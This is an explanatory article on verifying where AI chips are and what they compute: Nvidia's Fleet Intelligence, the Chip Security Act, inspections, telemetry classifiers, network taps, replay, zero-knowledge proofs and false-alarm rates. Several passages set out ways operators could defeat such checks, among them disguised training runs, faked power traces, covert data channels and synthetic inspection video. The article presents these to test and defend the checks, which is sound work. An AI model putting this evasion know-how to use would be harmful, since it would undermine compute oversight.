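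Nvidia has made the tool less voluntary in stages. In November 2026, it reportedly required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join in order to become official Nvidia partners, a status that gives them preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

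On 30 November, Nvidia announced the wider requirement for neoclouds outside the United States. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the company said the new safeguards are meant to "combat smuggling and diversion". The roughly 100,000 chips covered so far are only about 0.5% of Epoch's worldwide total, although that total includes other companies' chips. They are also a poor sample of the chips most likely to be smuggled, because a smuggler is unlikely to have volunteered.

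Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or how it will verify locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has not disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply.

News reports also disagree about who does the checking. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles as it tightens checks* says customers use the tool to verify their chips for BIS audits, while TechRadar says Nvidia does the verifying. This matters because a customer who assembles the evidence could leave some chips out, whereas Nvidia can compare the evidence with its own sales records.

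Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, presented Fleet Intelligence to the Senate as a way to detect and prevent diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. Nvidia has published the number of chips covered, but that number doesn't show how often the tool would detect a missing chip or flag an honest customer.

### The Chip Security Act

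Nvidia can change its own policy at any time, so supporters of location checks want Congress to require them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group of House members introduced a companion bill six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

The bill as introduced would require the Commerce Department to mandate location verification on controlled chips before export, within 180 days of enactment. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the bill as calling for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS about violations, such as a customer disabling the tracking.

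The bill does not require timed replies. Infobae lists three acceptable methods: site inspections, sworn statements from companies, and signals that the chip sends when it goes online. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says periodic audits would suit data centres that stay offline for security reasons.

In September 2026, CSET compared the costs of these options and found that the signal system was the cheapest, according to Infobae, which cites MIT Technology Review. It is cheaper than sworn statements because somebody has to prepare each statement, and it is of little use unless somebody else checks it. Software can send a million challenges for not much more than it costs to send a thousand.

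The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would direct Commerce to assess possible security mechanisms, analyse their costs and recommend a technically feasible and cost-effective set.

Supporters have been trying to attach chip controls to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They failed last year. In her opening statement at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed that failure on lobbying by Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and said members were working hard to pass the measures this year (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Congressional leaders agreed that month to include the Act in the defence bill, but it will not be law until Congress passes the bill.

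The hearing removed one argument against it. In 2025, Huang had said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December he acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any chips and said they came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

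The Act would help the government find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, plans to propose operating licences next year for that purpose.

### Objections from industry and from China

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act, saying its requirements were new, unproven and possibly unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, although they never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

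Nvidia now sells its own tool as a way to verify locations, so it is hard to argue that the idea cannot work. It is still fair to call it unproven, because nobody has published error rates for a large fleet that includes customers trying to cheat. Whether the 180-day deadline is feasible is harder to judge. Some critics say major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute replies that the necessary key is already in Nvidia's processors, and IAPS estimates that a system could be in place in as little as six months.

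*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that smugglers could route location signals through other computers, while honest companies would waste money on the system and on reporting false positives. The routing objection applies to a system that relies on internet addresses. If the system uses signed and timed replies, routing a reply through another computer only delays it, unless that computer also has the chip's key. The number of false positives would depend largely on whether the rules treated an unconfirmed location as a violation.

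Hoefer argues more convincingly that a chip's location means little by itself. A location check gives the same result whether a chip in Singapore is serving an American cloud company or an intermediary with ties to China. The November rule on remote access addresses this by requiring data centres to identify their customers.

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could act as backdoors, giving the United States access to Chinese systems. Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches. Transformer points out that a timed reply requires neither and doesn't expose the data the chip is processing. In the United States, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the required features could make the chips less secure.

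The Center for AI Safety answers that companies would hold the location data, with no live feed to government agencies, and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This is more likely to reassure an American company worried about its own government than a customer in Beijing or Kuala Lumpur, who may also distrust Nvidia and knows that Fleet Intelligence exists partly for BIS audits.

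Such a customer would need a technical guarantee. Open-source software helps by letting the customer see what data its own servers send, but not what Nvidia's cloud service does with that data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a secure device could measure its own location and reveal only that it was in an allowed area. No such device is in commercial use. If foreign buyers remain unconvinced, they may turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, although in September 2025 Transformer described these suppliers as far behind in quality and scale.

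### Counting, seals, cameras and surprise visits

Physical checks need no new chip technology. Scher and Thiergart say the checks could start immediately if governments granted access. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips did not leave. Rival states may well refuse each other access, although an exporter can make it a condition of sale.

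A simple count is weak evidence because a company with two sites could show inspectors the same chips at both. Inspectors can prevent this by recording serial numbers and visiting the sites at the same time. Serial number labels are easy to replace, so inspectors should also have some of the chips sign a cryptographic challenge. An inspector could bring a trusted server into the building to send the challenges, and the short distance would make the check on response times much more precise.

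Checking every chip by hand at a site with 10,000 chips would take about 104 hours, assuming eight chips per server and five minutes per server. Inspectors could instead check a random sample of 300 chips, which would take at most 25 hours and would probably reveal that chips were missing if 1% of them were.

A seal shows whether anyone has opened a door, crate or rack since the last visit. Seals suit equipment that can stay closed for months, but AI servers often need repairs. If 2% of those 10,000 chips failed each year, technicians would have to open about four racks a week. Each broken seal would be an alert until somebody matched it to a repair record. Seals would cause less trouble on crates in transit. They could also cover part of the journey, when the chips are off and cannot respond to a landmark.

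Cameras cover the time between visits. A camera at the loading bay can record a crate leaving, but it can't show which chips are inside, and a power cut leaves a gap in the footage that somebody has to explain. The operator also has to accept that the verifier will see its staff, deliveries and perhaps equipment layout. Cameras pointed only at the exits reveal less, but they miss any chips swapped inside the hall.

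Surprise visits make it riskier to remove chips between inspections and bring them back in time. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so returning 10,000 chips would mean moving about 160 tonnes. That would be difficult to do unnoticed with a day's notice, although returning 100 chips would take only one van.

Inspectors can use video where travel is too expensive. They tell someone on site where to point the camera and which labels to show. *Near-Term Verification Methods* warns that a video inspection is easier to stage than a physical visit, and that an operator might use AI to generate a false feed.

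The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, illustrates how a count can quickly go out of date. In November 2026, Huang said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips. At the December hearing, Warren said some of them were reportedly turning up in data centres illegally, including at a project in Shanghai. Both statements could be true if the chips left after the count. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips to China. The US Justice Department is investigating.

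Huang also told the senators that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some attempts to inspect shipments failed because access was blocked. An exporter's threat to stop sales works only on customers who still want more chips.

### Plan A's audited sites

Plan A would extend physical checks to the whole industry. Its registration and resale rules would give inspectors a list of the chips that should be at each audited site. They could pick serial numbers at random, examine the seals and camera recordings, and ask the owner for the resale permit or repair record of any missing chip.

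The plan expects the US and Chinese governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. To test whether they had, they could draw a sample of serial numbers from the manufacturers' sales records and ask each registered owner to produce the chip. If 1.5% were missing, a sample of 200 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. But the plan tolerates a few missing chips, so finding one would prove little, and the governments would need to estimate the share that is missing.

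The margin of error for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* chips, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about

*1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)*

With *p* = 1.5%, a margin of half a percentage point requires a sample of about 2,300 chips. That is a small fraction of the 20.2 million, even if inspectors have to travel to hundreds of sites to find them. However, the sample would leave out any chip that the manufacturer never recorded. A government that controlled its own chip factory could falsify the list before the sample was drawn, so inspectors would have to monitor the factories too.

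### Cost, intrusion and errors

| Method | Cost | What the operator reveals | Common false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed reply | Low per chip | Identity and rough location | A chip is off, or its network is slow | Someone has copied the key |
| On-site inspection | High | Equipment and layout | A clerical error in the register | Chips leave after the visit |
| Video walkthrough | Moderate | Whatever the auditor asks to see | An unreadable label or lost connection | A staged or synthetic video |
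| Seals and cameras | Moderate, plus maintenance | Deliveries, repairs and staff movements | A repair or power cut | A swap out of the camera's view |
| Sworn statement | Low to sign, more to check | What the company chooses to declare | An honest mistake | A lie |

The methods complement each other because they have different weaknesses. Someone with a copied key can pass a landmark server's check without the chip, but an inspector who asks to see the chip will find it missing. *Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests checking with timed replies first, then using video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

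BIS would struggle to make many of those visits itself. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but IAPS doubts that even this would give it all the resources it needs. Accredited private auditors could do the work, although no accreditation system exists yet.

A verifier can make fewer visits by reviewing unconfirmed chips in groups. Chips in one building share cables, so if 5,000 of them become slow to reply at once, the likely cause is a single network fault, and a phone call may be enough to confirm this. A single 72-chip rack that stops replying while the racks beside it reply on time is more suspicious, as is a whole shipment that has never replied.

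## Checking what the chips are computing

A chip can be in the right building and still run a forbidden job. To find out what it is doing, a verifier can study readings that chips and networks already produce, such as power use and traffic. It can also record the data entering and leaving the chips and check samples later. The readings are available today and cost little to collect, but an operator may be able to disguise or falsify them. Recorded data would be much harder to fake, but a complete system for recording and checking it has been proposed but not built.

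### What training looks like to a cloud provider

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what cloud providers can measure without reading a customer's data. A provider knows which servers a customer has reserved and for how long. For maintenance, it also measures energy use and network traffic. Some providers record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Providers don't collect the customer's code, data or training settings, because that would violate the customer's privacy.

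Training and inference leave different patterns in these records because they do different arithmetic. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To answer a question, it puts each token through its weights once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as many operations. For a model with *N* weights, the usual estimates per token are

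*inference: 2N operations*

*training: 2N + 4N = 6N operations*

The backward pass also creates a lot of traffic between servers, because chips training copies of the same model have to combine their adjustments, known as gradients, after each step. Little of this data leaves the building. Inference produces a steady flow of data to and from users and much less between racks. Chips generating text also spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory, so they typically do less than half the arithmetic they could.

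Some jobs, such as reinforcement learning runs, fit neither pattern. The model makes many attempts at a task and then trains on the results, so much of the run is inference. A provider could classify every hour of that inference correctly and still not notice that it was part of a training run.

Seferis and Fist focus mainly on "compute structuring", which they compare to splitting a large bank transaction to stay below a reporting limit. A customer could train a model in stages at different providers, spread one run over several accounts, or disguise the run as another kind of job. They argue that providers could probably detect all of these by comparing records. This assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, that they know who their customers are, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. Seferis and Fist would count the system as a success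 if evasion stretched a typical run from about 100 days to three years or more, because the model would be out of date by the time it was done.

They argue from scenarios, and they acknowledge that getting different countries to share reports would be politically difficult. Their argument also depends on each provider being able to tell training from other work on its own chips.

### A test on 1,404 runs

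In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether that is possible. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, ranging from a laptop chip to the latest data-centre chips. Of the jobs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included physics simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. Once a second, software took nine readings from each chip, including its power, temperature, memory use and data traffic with the rest of the computer. The readings come from counters built into the chips, and taking them doesn't slow the job down. A more detailed profiling tool that other researchers have used adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time.

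Rahman and Tajdari used the readings to build a classifier, which was right 98.2% of the time on runs not used to build it. It recognised 98.9% of the training runs and mistook 3.06% of the other runs for training. It worked almost as well with five seconds of readings as with thirty.

They then tried to defeat their own classifier. Over five rounds they devised 20 families of disguise, such as adding idle time, mixing training with inference and imitating cryptocurrency mining. To simulate an operator using a new disguise, they trained the classifier on 19 families and tested it on the one left out. Its average accuracy was 92.2%. Detection fell below 90% for five of the 20 families, and on the hardest disguises accuracy was between 43% and 87%. At worst, the classifier missed more than half of the hidden training. Watching for longer might not help much, because a disguise that works for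 one minute will probably work for the next.

The disguised training runs that were hardest to detect all used a single chip. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of training that used several chips. That is encouraging because large runs need thousands of chips, but the largest test used only eight.

The classifier's accuracy also depends on the hardware it was trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on one type of data-centre chip and tested it on another, it was consistently more than 90% accurate. When they trained it on consumer chips, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%, which is worse than chance. A verifier would be wise to collect new training examples whenever a new generation of chips comes out.

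All these results assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. That is reasonable when a cloud provider is monitoring a customer, because the provider controls the machine. But an operator that owns the chips could switch off the counters or send the verifier invented figures. Rahman and Tajdari say that preventing this would require protection built into the hardware.

A verifier could use its own power meter instead, but the operator can still influence what the meter measures. In July 2026, a self-described non-expert who was assessing Plan A's verification methods asked the AI model Fable to train a small neural network so that a graph of the chip's power use would trace the outline of a reclining man. Fable did a decent job, and the training was genuine. This was one chip and one small network, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses eight readings besides power. Still, the result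 suggests that a power meter alone is not reliable when the operator has a reason to cheat.

Because the classifier estimates the probability that a job is training, a verifier can add a third label, "potentially training", for jobs that don't clearly belong in "training" or "not training". For example, it could clear jobs with a probability below 10%, treat those above 90% as training, and label the rest "potentially training". The provider would then look more closely at that third group, perhaps by asking the customer what the job was or by examining more detailed records.

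The provider could save itself some work by first adding up the computation used by each customer's doubtful jobs. If the reporting threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the jobs total 10^23 FLOP in a year, it hardly matters what they were computing. It matters a great deal if they total 8 × 10^24, especially if the customer also rents chips elsewhere.

### From the cable to the sealed room

In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya proposes replacing these clues with a record of the data itself. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to translate a letter. The request enters a group of perhaps a few hundred chips through a cable with a network tap. The tap copies the passing data and calculates a hash for each batch of network packets, without identifying which packets contain the letter. Cankaya wants the taps to be too simple to reprogram, so that hackers have almost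 nothing to attack.

The hashes travel to the verifier along an optical fibre. A splitter in the fibre gives the operator an identical copy, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and check that nothing else is leaving. The tap doesn't timestamp the hashes, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a secret message. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive. The operator also re-sends the signal at random or fixed intervals, in case the tap has hidden a message in the timing. The verifier's equipment then checks that the hashes are unchanged.

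The operator stores the letter, the translation and all the other data. It also keeps a list, called a manifest, of which hashes belong to which file.

Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including one from the translation, and sends its choice through a one-way link to the sealed computers. The operator must supply the matching data and the technical details needed to repeat the job. Each computer checks the data against the hash, puts the packets back together and runs the same model on the same letter. If the same translation comes out, the computers check whether the rules allowed that model and that use. If nothing is wrong, they need to release only the hashes they checked.

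Repeating the job quickly takes powerful AI chips, which are too complicated for either side to trust completely. Cankaya proposes putting a small, trusted computer in charge of them. This computer gives the AI chips the letter but not the operator's translation, then compares their translation with the operator's. A tampered-with chip could not fake a match, because it would not have the operator's translation to copy.

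If the operator can't produce data that fits a hash, it fails the check. If the data fits but the rerun gives a different answer, or if the sealed computers disagree with each other, the discrepancy has to be investigated. Deciding whether the cause was cheating or a fault is a separate problem. The operator also has to worry about fake faults, since a dishonest verifier could use each one to leak one bit of information. Cankaya suggests agreeing in advance on how many faults are acceptable.

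The taps are useful only if data has no other way out of the building. An operator might try to send data by radio or through the power cables, so the design also needs guards, sensors, filters and jamming equipment. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to limit these hidden channels to less than a few thousand bits per second, but not to close them completely.

Training is harder to record than inference. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a model by itself, so taps around each group capture all the relevant traffic. A large training run connects many groups, so the verifier would have to put taps around the whole cluster or on the very fast links inside it.

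### Oxford's gateway

In April 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a related design, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Cankaya is also its lead author, so the two designs are not independent support for the same idea. The Oxford paper covers only the recording stage and leaves replay to others. It would place a gateway where the data centre connects to the outside world, whereas Cankaya's later draft also allows taps around each group of chips.

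Besides copying data, the gateway overwrites some header fields in every network packet with random numbers. The sender can fill in these fields almost freely, so an operator could otherwise use them to smuggle information out. Each side contributes to every number, so neither can choose it. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

The operator would have to store everything that passed through. For 100,000 chips running at full capacity, the paper estimates a worst case of 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to hold that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

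The gateway is meant to keep the results of secret work from leaving the building, but it doesn't stop the work itself. An operator could train a forbidden model inside and then try to get it out slowly. Faked hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day across 200,000 chips. The model's answers would leak much more if the verifier accepts replays that are only approximately right.

### What the taps would cost

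Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimated the cost of taps in different parts of a data centre.

| Where the taps go | What they record | Share of data-centre cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the site | Requests, answers and operators' commands | About 0.01% |
| Links to storage | Data read, models loaded and saved | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between chips | Samples of gradients and other intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% |

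Taps at the edge are cheap because text takes up little space. Cankaya calculates that a group of 256 chips might produce 385,000 tokens a second. At 250 bytes per token, most of it overhead, this is 0.77 gigabits per second, which a cheap network card can handle. For a site with 200,000 chips, he allowed for 100 times the traffic that the answers alone would need, and the parts came to $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus.

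At 0.2–1.5%, taps on the links between chips would cost $19 million to $140 million at a site like Colossus. They would have to sample traffic at random because there is too much to record in full. They would also miss traffic inside the racks, where chips often communicate through copper wires. A splitter can divide the light in a glass fibre, but tapping copper means reading and re-sending the signal, probably with the manufacturer's help. Google connects more than 9,000 of its chips in a single group, so taps between groups might miss an entire frontier training run.

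These estimates cover parts and installation for a product that doesn't exist yet. The estimates for internal links are the least certain, because engineers don't yet know whether enough light would remain after the split for the fastest connections to work.

### Must a replay match exactly?

The most serious technical objection to this approach is that an honest rerun may give a different answer. AI chips round their results after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, if a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

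AI chips round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. They do trillions of additions, and the order can change with the number of requests they process together. A tiny difference may lead the model to choose another word, which can change the rest of the answer. The new answer has a completely different hash.

The verifier could accept answers that are nearly right, but a cheater could then hide information in the small errors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that about 0.1 bits per token could be hidden this way, even with a careful statistical check. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second. At that rate, an operator who controlled all the outputs could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

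Cankaya's answer is to record whatever affects the rounding. His draft lists five things:

1. the type of chip
2. the exact model weights
3. how the work was divided among the chips
4. the software versions
5. the number of requests in each batch.

Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment during inference. A verifier with a record of it can repeat the additions in the original order, even on different hardware. Cankaya has done this with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using software that imitates the original chip's arithmetic. He describes the software as a proof of concept that he has not optimised for speed.

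Keeping such a record also partly addresses the commenter's fear that data centres would have to freeze their software. An operator could install an update as long as it logged the change and kept the old version. The commenter's remaining doubt was about training, where one unexplained rounding difference near the start would change everything after it.

A verifier could check a training run by repeating only part of it. The operator would save the state of the model at regular intervals and give the verifier a hash of each copy. The verifier would then choose one interval at random, repeat the training from the copy saved at its start, and check whether the result matches the next copy.

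Suppose an operator divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 1,000 equal parts. Repeating one part to check it would take 1,000 H100s about three days at 40% utilisation, which is far more computing than rerunning one translation. Storage would be affordable. Each saved copy of a model the size of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, might take up 10–20 terabytes, so a thousand copies would need around 15,000 terabytes, or roughly €270,000 worth of hard drives at the Oxford paper's prices.

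The steps would still have to match exactly, and some evidence suggests that they can. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published software that gives the same result each time, and the company reports little loss of speed. DeepSeek and the US company Thinking Machines reportedly both use such software in real training runs, and Thinking Machines puts the slowdown at 5%. But a company repeating its own work on its own machines has an easier task than a rival government repeating it in a sealed room. Until training checks are ready, Cankaya would rely on audits of finished models.

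### Proofs instead of replay

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a sealed room. It is a mathematical proof that a calculation was done correctly, and it reveals nothing about the private data used. The operator could prove that a declared model produced a certain answer without showing anyone its weights.

The drawback is that each proof takes a lot of computing. In the work that Cankaya's draft relies on, one Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights on 2,048 tokens. At that speed, a chip can produce about 108 proofs a day.

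Random sampling makes this more useful than it sounds. If a share *p* of the answers is bad and *n* random proofs all succeed, the verifier can be 95% confident that

*p < 3 ÷ n, approximately*

Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day, while another 100 chips produce proofs. Those 100 chips can complete about 10,800 proofs a day, or one for every 1.6 million requests. If all the proofs succeed, the verifier can rule out that more than 0.028% of requests are non-compliant.

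This figure applies only to inference, and to a day with no failed proofs. The verifier must sample from a complete list of requests, which it would need the taps to obtain. The model is also small by current standards. If proving time grows with model size as it has in tests so far, a model 100 times larger would need 1,000 proving chips for the same result.

An operator could answer up to about 4.8 million of its 17 billion daily requests with an undeclared model and stay below the 0.028% limit. It could not do so for long, because the verifier takes a new sample every day. An operator that answered only 48,000 requests a day this way would have a 3% chance of getting caught on any one day, but a 95% chance over 100 days.

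These proofs show which model produced an answer but not whether the answer was put to a permitted use. If an approved model wrote the text for a covert influence campaign, the proof would still succeed. The proofs also use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, and no one has yet found a way to reproduce the chips' exact rounding inside a proof with a reasonable amount of computation.

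### Making a data centre unfit for training

Another approach is to leave a data centre good enough for inference but too slow for training. Plan A would use several tools to do this, and the July 2026 assessment looked at how well they might work. The assessment's target was a thousandfold slowdown in hidden training. Slowing hidden training on monitored chips any further would achieve little, because Plan A's optimistic estimate is that 0.1% of the world's compute will escape monitoring, and a cheater would use that instead.

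The simplest method is to remove the fast network between racks and limit the speed of the ordinary one. The assessment's rough figures, some of which came from ChatGPT, suggest that a rack serving users sends and receives only a few megabytes a second, so a limit of 10 megabytes a second would do little harm to inference. The gradients for a trillion-weight model are about a terabyte, which would take more than a day to leave the rack at that limit.

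However, researchers have developed training methods that need much less communication. One 72-billion-weight model was trained by 20 groups of chips that compressed their updates 146-fold and exchanged them only once every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a model with a trillion weights, every five minutes of computing would require about 50 minutes of sending updates. This would slow training about tenfold, far short of the thousandfold target. Whether the method would work with thousands of groups is unknown.

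The verifier could also wipe each rack's memory regularly, so that a hidden training run would keep losing its progress. It would fill the memory with random data and then ask for pieces of that data back, to check that no room was left for anything else. In an early test by the engineering company Amodo Design, wiping a rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched, mostly in its solid-state drives. A Plan A author replied that a wipe might take 43 minutes if the drives were kept outside the racks.

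The assessment raised more concern about replay on computers that the verifier trusts. At 1,000 bits a second, stealing a model with a trillion weights would take about 250 years, but a valuable research idea might fit in a few pages and so be stolen much faster. The Plan A author agreed that this could be a problem.

Compartmentalisation, a proposal by Daniel Reuter and colleagues, is meant to avoid this by keeping the replay on computers that the operator trusts. The operator first fixes its code and model weights. For each output, it must then show that it can reproduce the output from that fixed copy with a small amount of input and a limited amount of computing. The verifier sees how much data and computing each output needed, but not the data itself.

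These limits should allow inference and rule out training. One of the proposal's authors explained that a million tokens of input take up only about two megabytes. Repeating a training step would require the model's current state, which for Kimi K3 is several million times larger. Splitting the run into smaller pieces doesn't help much, because each piece still needs that state.

The assessment called the idea promising but did not decide whether it works. Plan A asked how the verifier would know that the fixed weights belonged to an approved model, and suggested combining the method with memory wipes and traffic limits. The sizes are at least easy to check, which makes compartmentalisation more attractive than using a computer to recognise every possible training program.

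The assessor was also optimistic about zero-knowledge proofs, although in the assessment's own tests on tiny models, a proof took more than a million times as long as the original calculation. With 0.1% of a data centre's computing set aside for proofs, the operator could still prove one token in a billion. The assessor first estimated that a cheater could smuggle only a few gigabytes between racks before it should expect to get caught, but raised this to tens of terabytes after a discussion in the comments, because each step also produces a large amount of working data. The assessor still thought this was acceptable, but tens of terabytes would be enough to move the entire training state of Kimi K3. On those figures, proofs would also need a much higher sampling rate or strict traffic limits.

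### What has run on real hardware

Most of the parts exist in some form, but often for another purpose or at a much smaller scale.

| Tool | What has run | What is still a design or an open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry classifier | 1,404 runs on up to eight chips at once | Counters that the chips' owner cannot falsify |
| Network taps | Commercial taps in stock exchanges and secure networks | Taps that two rival states can both check |
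| Gateway that cleans headers | A reprogrammed network switch, and a slow software simulation of the Oxford design | The gateway itself |
| Exact replay | Imitation of a chip's arithmetic for a small model | Fast replay of frontier models, and replay of training by an outsider |
| Sealed room | Similar equipment for checking nuclear warheads | A version for AI data |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A 13-billion-weight model on one chip | Frontier models with exact rounding |
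| Memory wipes | An early test on real equipment | A quick and complete wipe |

The telemetry classifier is the closest to being ready for use. A cloud provider could run something like it on its customers' workloads now, because the provider already controls the machines. It would be much less useful for rival states monitoring each other until someone protects the counters from tampering.

Network taps have the best record outside AI. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading data, partly because regulators require accurate records. But the exchange trusts its own equipment and doesn't have to prove to a hostile government that the taps send only hashes. The Oxford team's software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of the speed of a single 100-gigabit link, although dedicated hardware has cleaned headers at the link's full speed.

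More people are starting to work on these problems. In May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers attended, and topics included repeating computations, zero-knowledge proofs and analogue sensors.

For a first demonstration of taps and replay, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* suggests connecting just one inference server, one gateway and one verification server. It estimates that the main requirement would be a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Specialists could then try to smuggle data past the gateway, which would test the design much better than further calculations.

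## How many false alarms to expect

Nobody appears to have published a false-alarm rate measured at working data centres under a monitoring scheme. Most of these schemes don't exist yet, and Nvidia has not said how often Fleet Intelligence flags an honest customer. The published rates come from simulated data centres, tests on a few chips and replays of recorded answers.

Researchers chose some of those rates rather than measuring them, including the 1% false-alarm rate for Kimpson and colleagues' power meter. In their main test, they simulated 200 five-minute recordings of sites doing declared inference, scored each for a training-like rhythm in its power use, and set the threshold so that 1% of the scores would exceed it. The simulated sites also ran a few small training jobs in the background, so the threshold allows for those. But 1% of 200 is only two recordings, so the true rate could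 easily be twice as high. The team also had to choose how strongly power use would fluctuate during the simulated inference. At a real site, a verifier would have to set the threshold from recordings that it knows contain no training, or from artificial ones based on the site's own readings.

Very low false-alarm rates are hard to demonstrate. It would take about three million checks without a false alarm to support a claim of at most one false alarm per million checks, by the same 3 ÷ *n* rule as for random proofs.

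### Why most alerts can be false

In a hypothetical example, a verifier monitors 10,000 clusters of chips, and 5 of them are breaking the rules. Its detector catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest clusters. On average, it flags 4.5 of the 5 violators and about 100 of the 9,995 honest clusters. Only about 4% of the alerts are real, despite the 1% false alarm rate.

For a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

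*share of alerts that are real = bd ÷ (bd + (1 − b)f)*

If 500 of the clusters were in violation instead of 5, 83% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. Nobody knows how common violations are in AI compute. Monitoring should make them rarer if it deters anyone, so almost all the alerts from a system that was a very effective deterrent would be false alarms.

The base rate also explains why a detector can look much better in a test than it would in service. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a precision of 97.39%, meaning that about 97 of every 100 runs it labelled as training were training. But about 62% of the runs in the test were training. If the classifier examined the 10,000 invented clusters once, its false-alarm rate of 3.06% would produce about 306 false alerts and 5 real ones, so fewer than 2% of the alerts would be real.

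Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even less informative. RegTech Analyst's *Reducing false positives in AI risk detection* makes this point about software that searches company messages for misconduct, and reports that often fewer than 0.01% of messages contain any. Software that cleared every message would then be more than 99.99% accurate but detect no misconduct. The article draws on the views of Theta Lake, a company in the surveillance business, so its figure is not an independent measurement.

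### Adding a second sensor

Suppose the verifier adds a second detector of the same quality and acts only when both raise an alert. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag a given honest cluster one time in 10,000, leaving about one false alert. Both will catch a given violation 81% of the time, so about four of the five violators will still be flagged. About four in five alerts are now real, but the verifier misses nearly twice as many violations as before.

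| Rule for raising an alert | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Either of two sensors | 4.95 | 199 | 2% |
| Both of two sensors | 4.05 | 1 | 80% |
| Any two of three sensors | 4.86 | 3 | 62% |
| Both of two, with a tenth of false alarms shared | 4.05 | 11 | 27% |
| Both of two, with half of false alarms shared | 4.05 | 50 | 7% |

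Requiring alerts from both sensors also helps a cheater, who then has to fool only one of them. Rahman and Tajdari argue that monitoring the chip, the cluster and the building is harder to evade because an operator would have to evade all three at once. That is true if an alert from any one of them is enough to open a case, but then their false alarms add up. Requiring two alerts out of three is a good compromise in the table. It catches 97% of violations with about three false alerts, and a cheater has to fool two sensors.

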